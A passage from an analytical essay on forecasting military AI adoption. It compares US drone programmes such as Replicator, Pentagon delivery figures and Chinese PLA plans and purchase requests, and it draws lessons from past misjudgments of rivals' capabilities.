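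The final trial should take place in late 2027. Even if its winners deliver on time, many of their drones will arrive in 2028. The Pentagon could still say it met the goal by counting orders, so forecasters should decide in advance whether "acquire" means ordering or receiving.

The programme has still delivered far more drones in months than Replicator did in two years, but they are simpler. Most of the first batch are first-person-view drones, which a pilot usually steers through the drone's camera, so the count is little evidence of AI use. In July 2026 the Pentagon official responsible for building up American industry said its output was still a fraction of Ukraine's, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine's wartime output* (2026). *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks,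 including industry, bureaucracy, testing and military culture.

In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems that year to US forces in the Middle East, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). But about 95% of them were for defence against drones. Only about 1,300 were attack drones, and just over 100 were unmanned boats or submarines. Hicks had designed Replicator mainly for the Pacific.

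In September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would both buy and use drones. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target date of 1 October 2027, which depends on Congress passing the necessary legislation. An interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command. The Pentagon can meet the target date by opening a headquarters, regardless of what equipment the command has by then.

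### Documents or purchases

For the United States, purchases were a better early sign than plans or officials' statements. In 2024, officials' statements suggested that thousands of Replicator drones would arrive by the following August, while the contracts suggested only that thousands would arrive eventually, which was closer to the truth. But deliveries also lagged behind orders. Judging by the first Gauntlet, perhaps 60% of an order will arrive by its due date, and less if the product is new or complicated.

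China's military plans and purchase requests both correctly showed the direction the PLA was taking, but neither showed what it had fielded. The plans named AI as a priority years before it made up a large part of public purchasing. The requests then showed which uses interested the PLA most, and their small budgets suggested that it was still experimenting. As a description of the PLA in 2020, "intelligentised warfare" overstated its capabilities, but public contracts alone could understate them because the most advanced systems may be secret.

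### Plans that justify a response

Governments also use rivals' plans to argue for their own programmes. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, cited China's ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade. It recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached US$32 billion in 2026. This ambition matches the 2030 goal in China's 2017 plan, which Schmidt had already treated as a timetable. The plan was weak evidence of how fast China would advance, though more research may have been a good idea anyway.

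Replicator is another example. Hicks justified it by China's advantage in "mass", meaning its larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, which outsiders can count. Asia Times says it was also meant to prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan as early as 2027. The PLA's published goal for that year does not mention Taiwan. The link between the date and Taiwan rests partly on intelligence. In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. Treating a date for readiness as a date for war could lead a government to buy whatever it can get quickly instead of better weapons that take longer. Some observers also worried that Replicator would take money from munitions and anti-ship missiles for the Pacific.

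A well-documented case of a country misjudging a rival's plans comes from the Cold War. In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about how fast his country was making them. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed to build such a large nuclear arsenal.

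China could make the same mistake about the United States. Many of the PLA's AI requests aim to counter American strengths at sea and in space, and Chinese experts cite publicly reported American tests as evidence that the United States is ahead. A Chinese analyst who believed the Pentagon's December 2024 statement would have expected at least twice as many Replicator drones as the Pentagon delivered. Most of the experts Bresnick cites already worried that military AI would encourage arms races and pre-emptive strikes.
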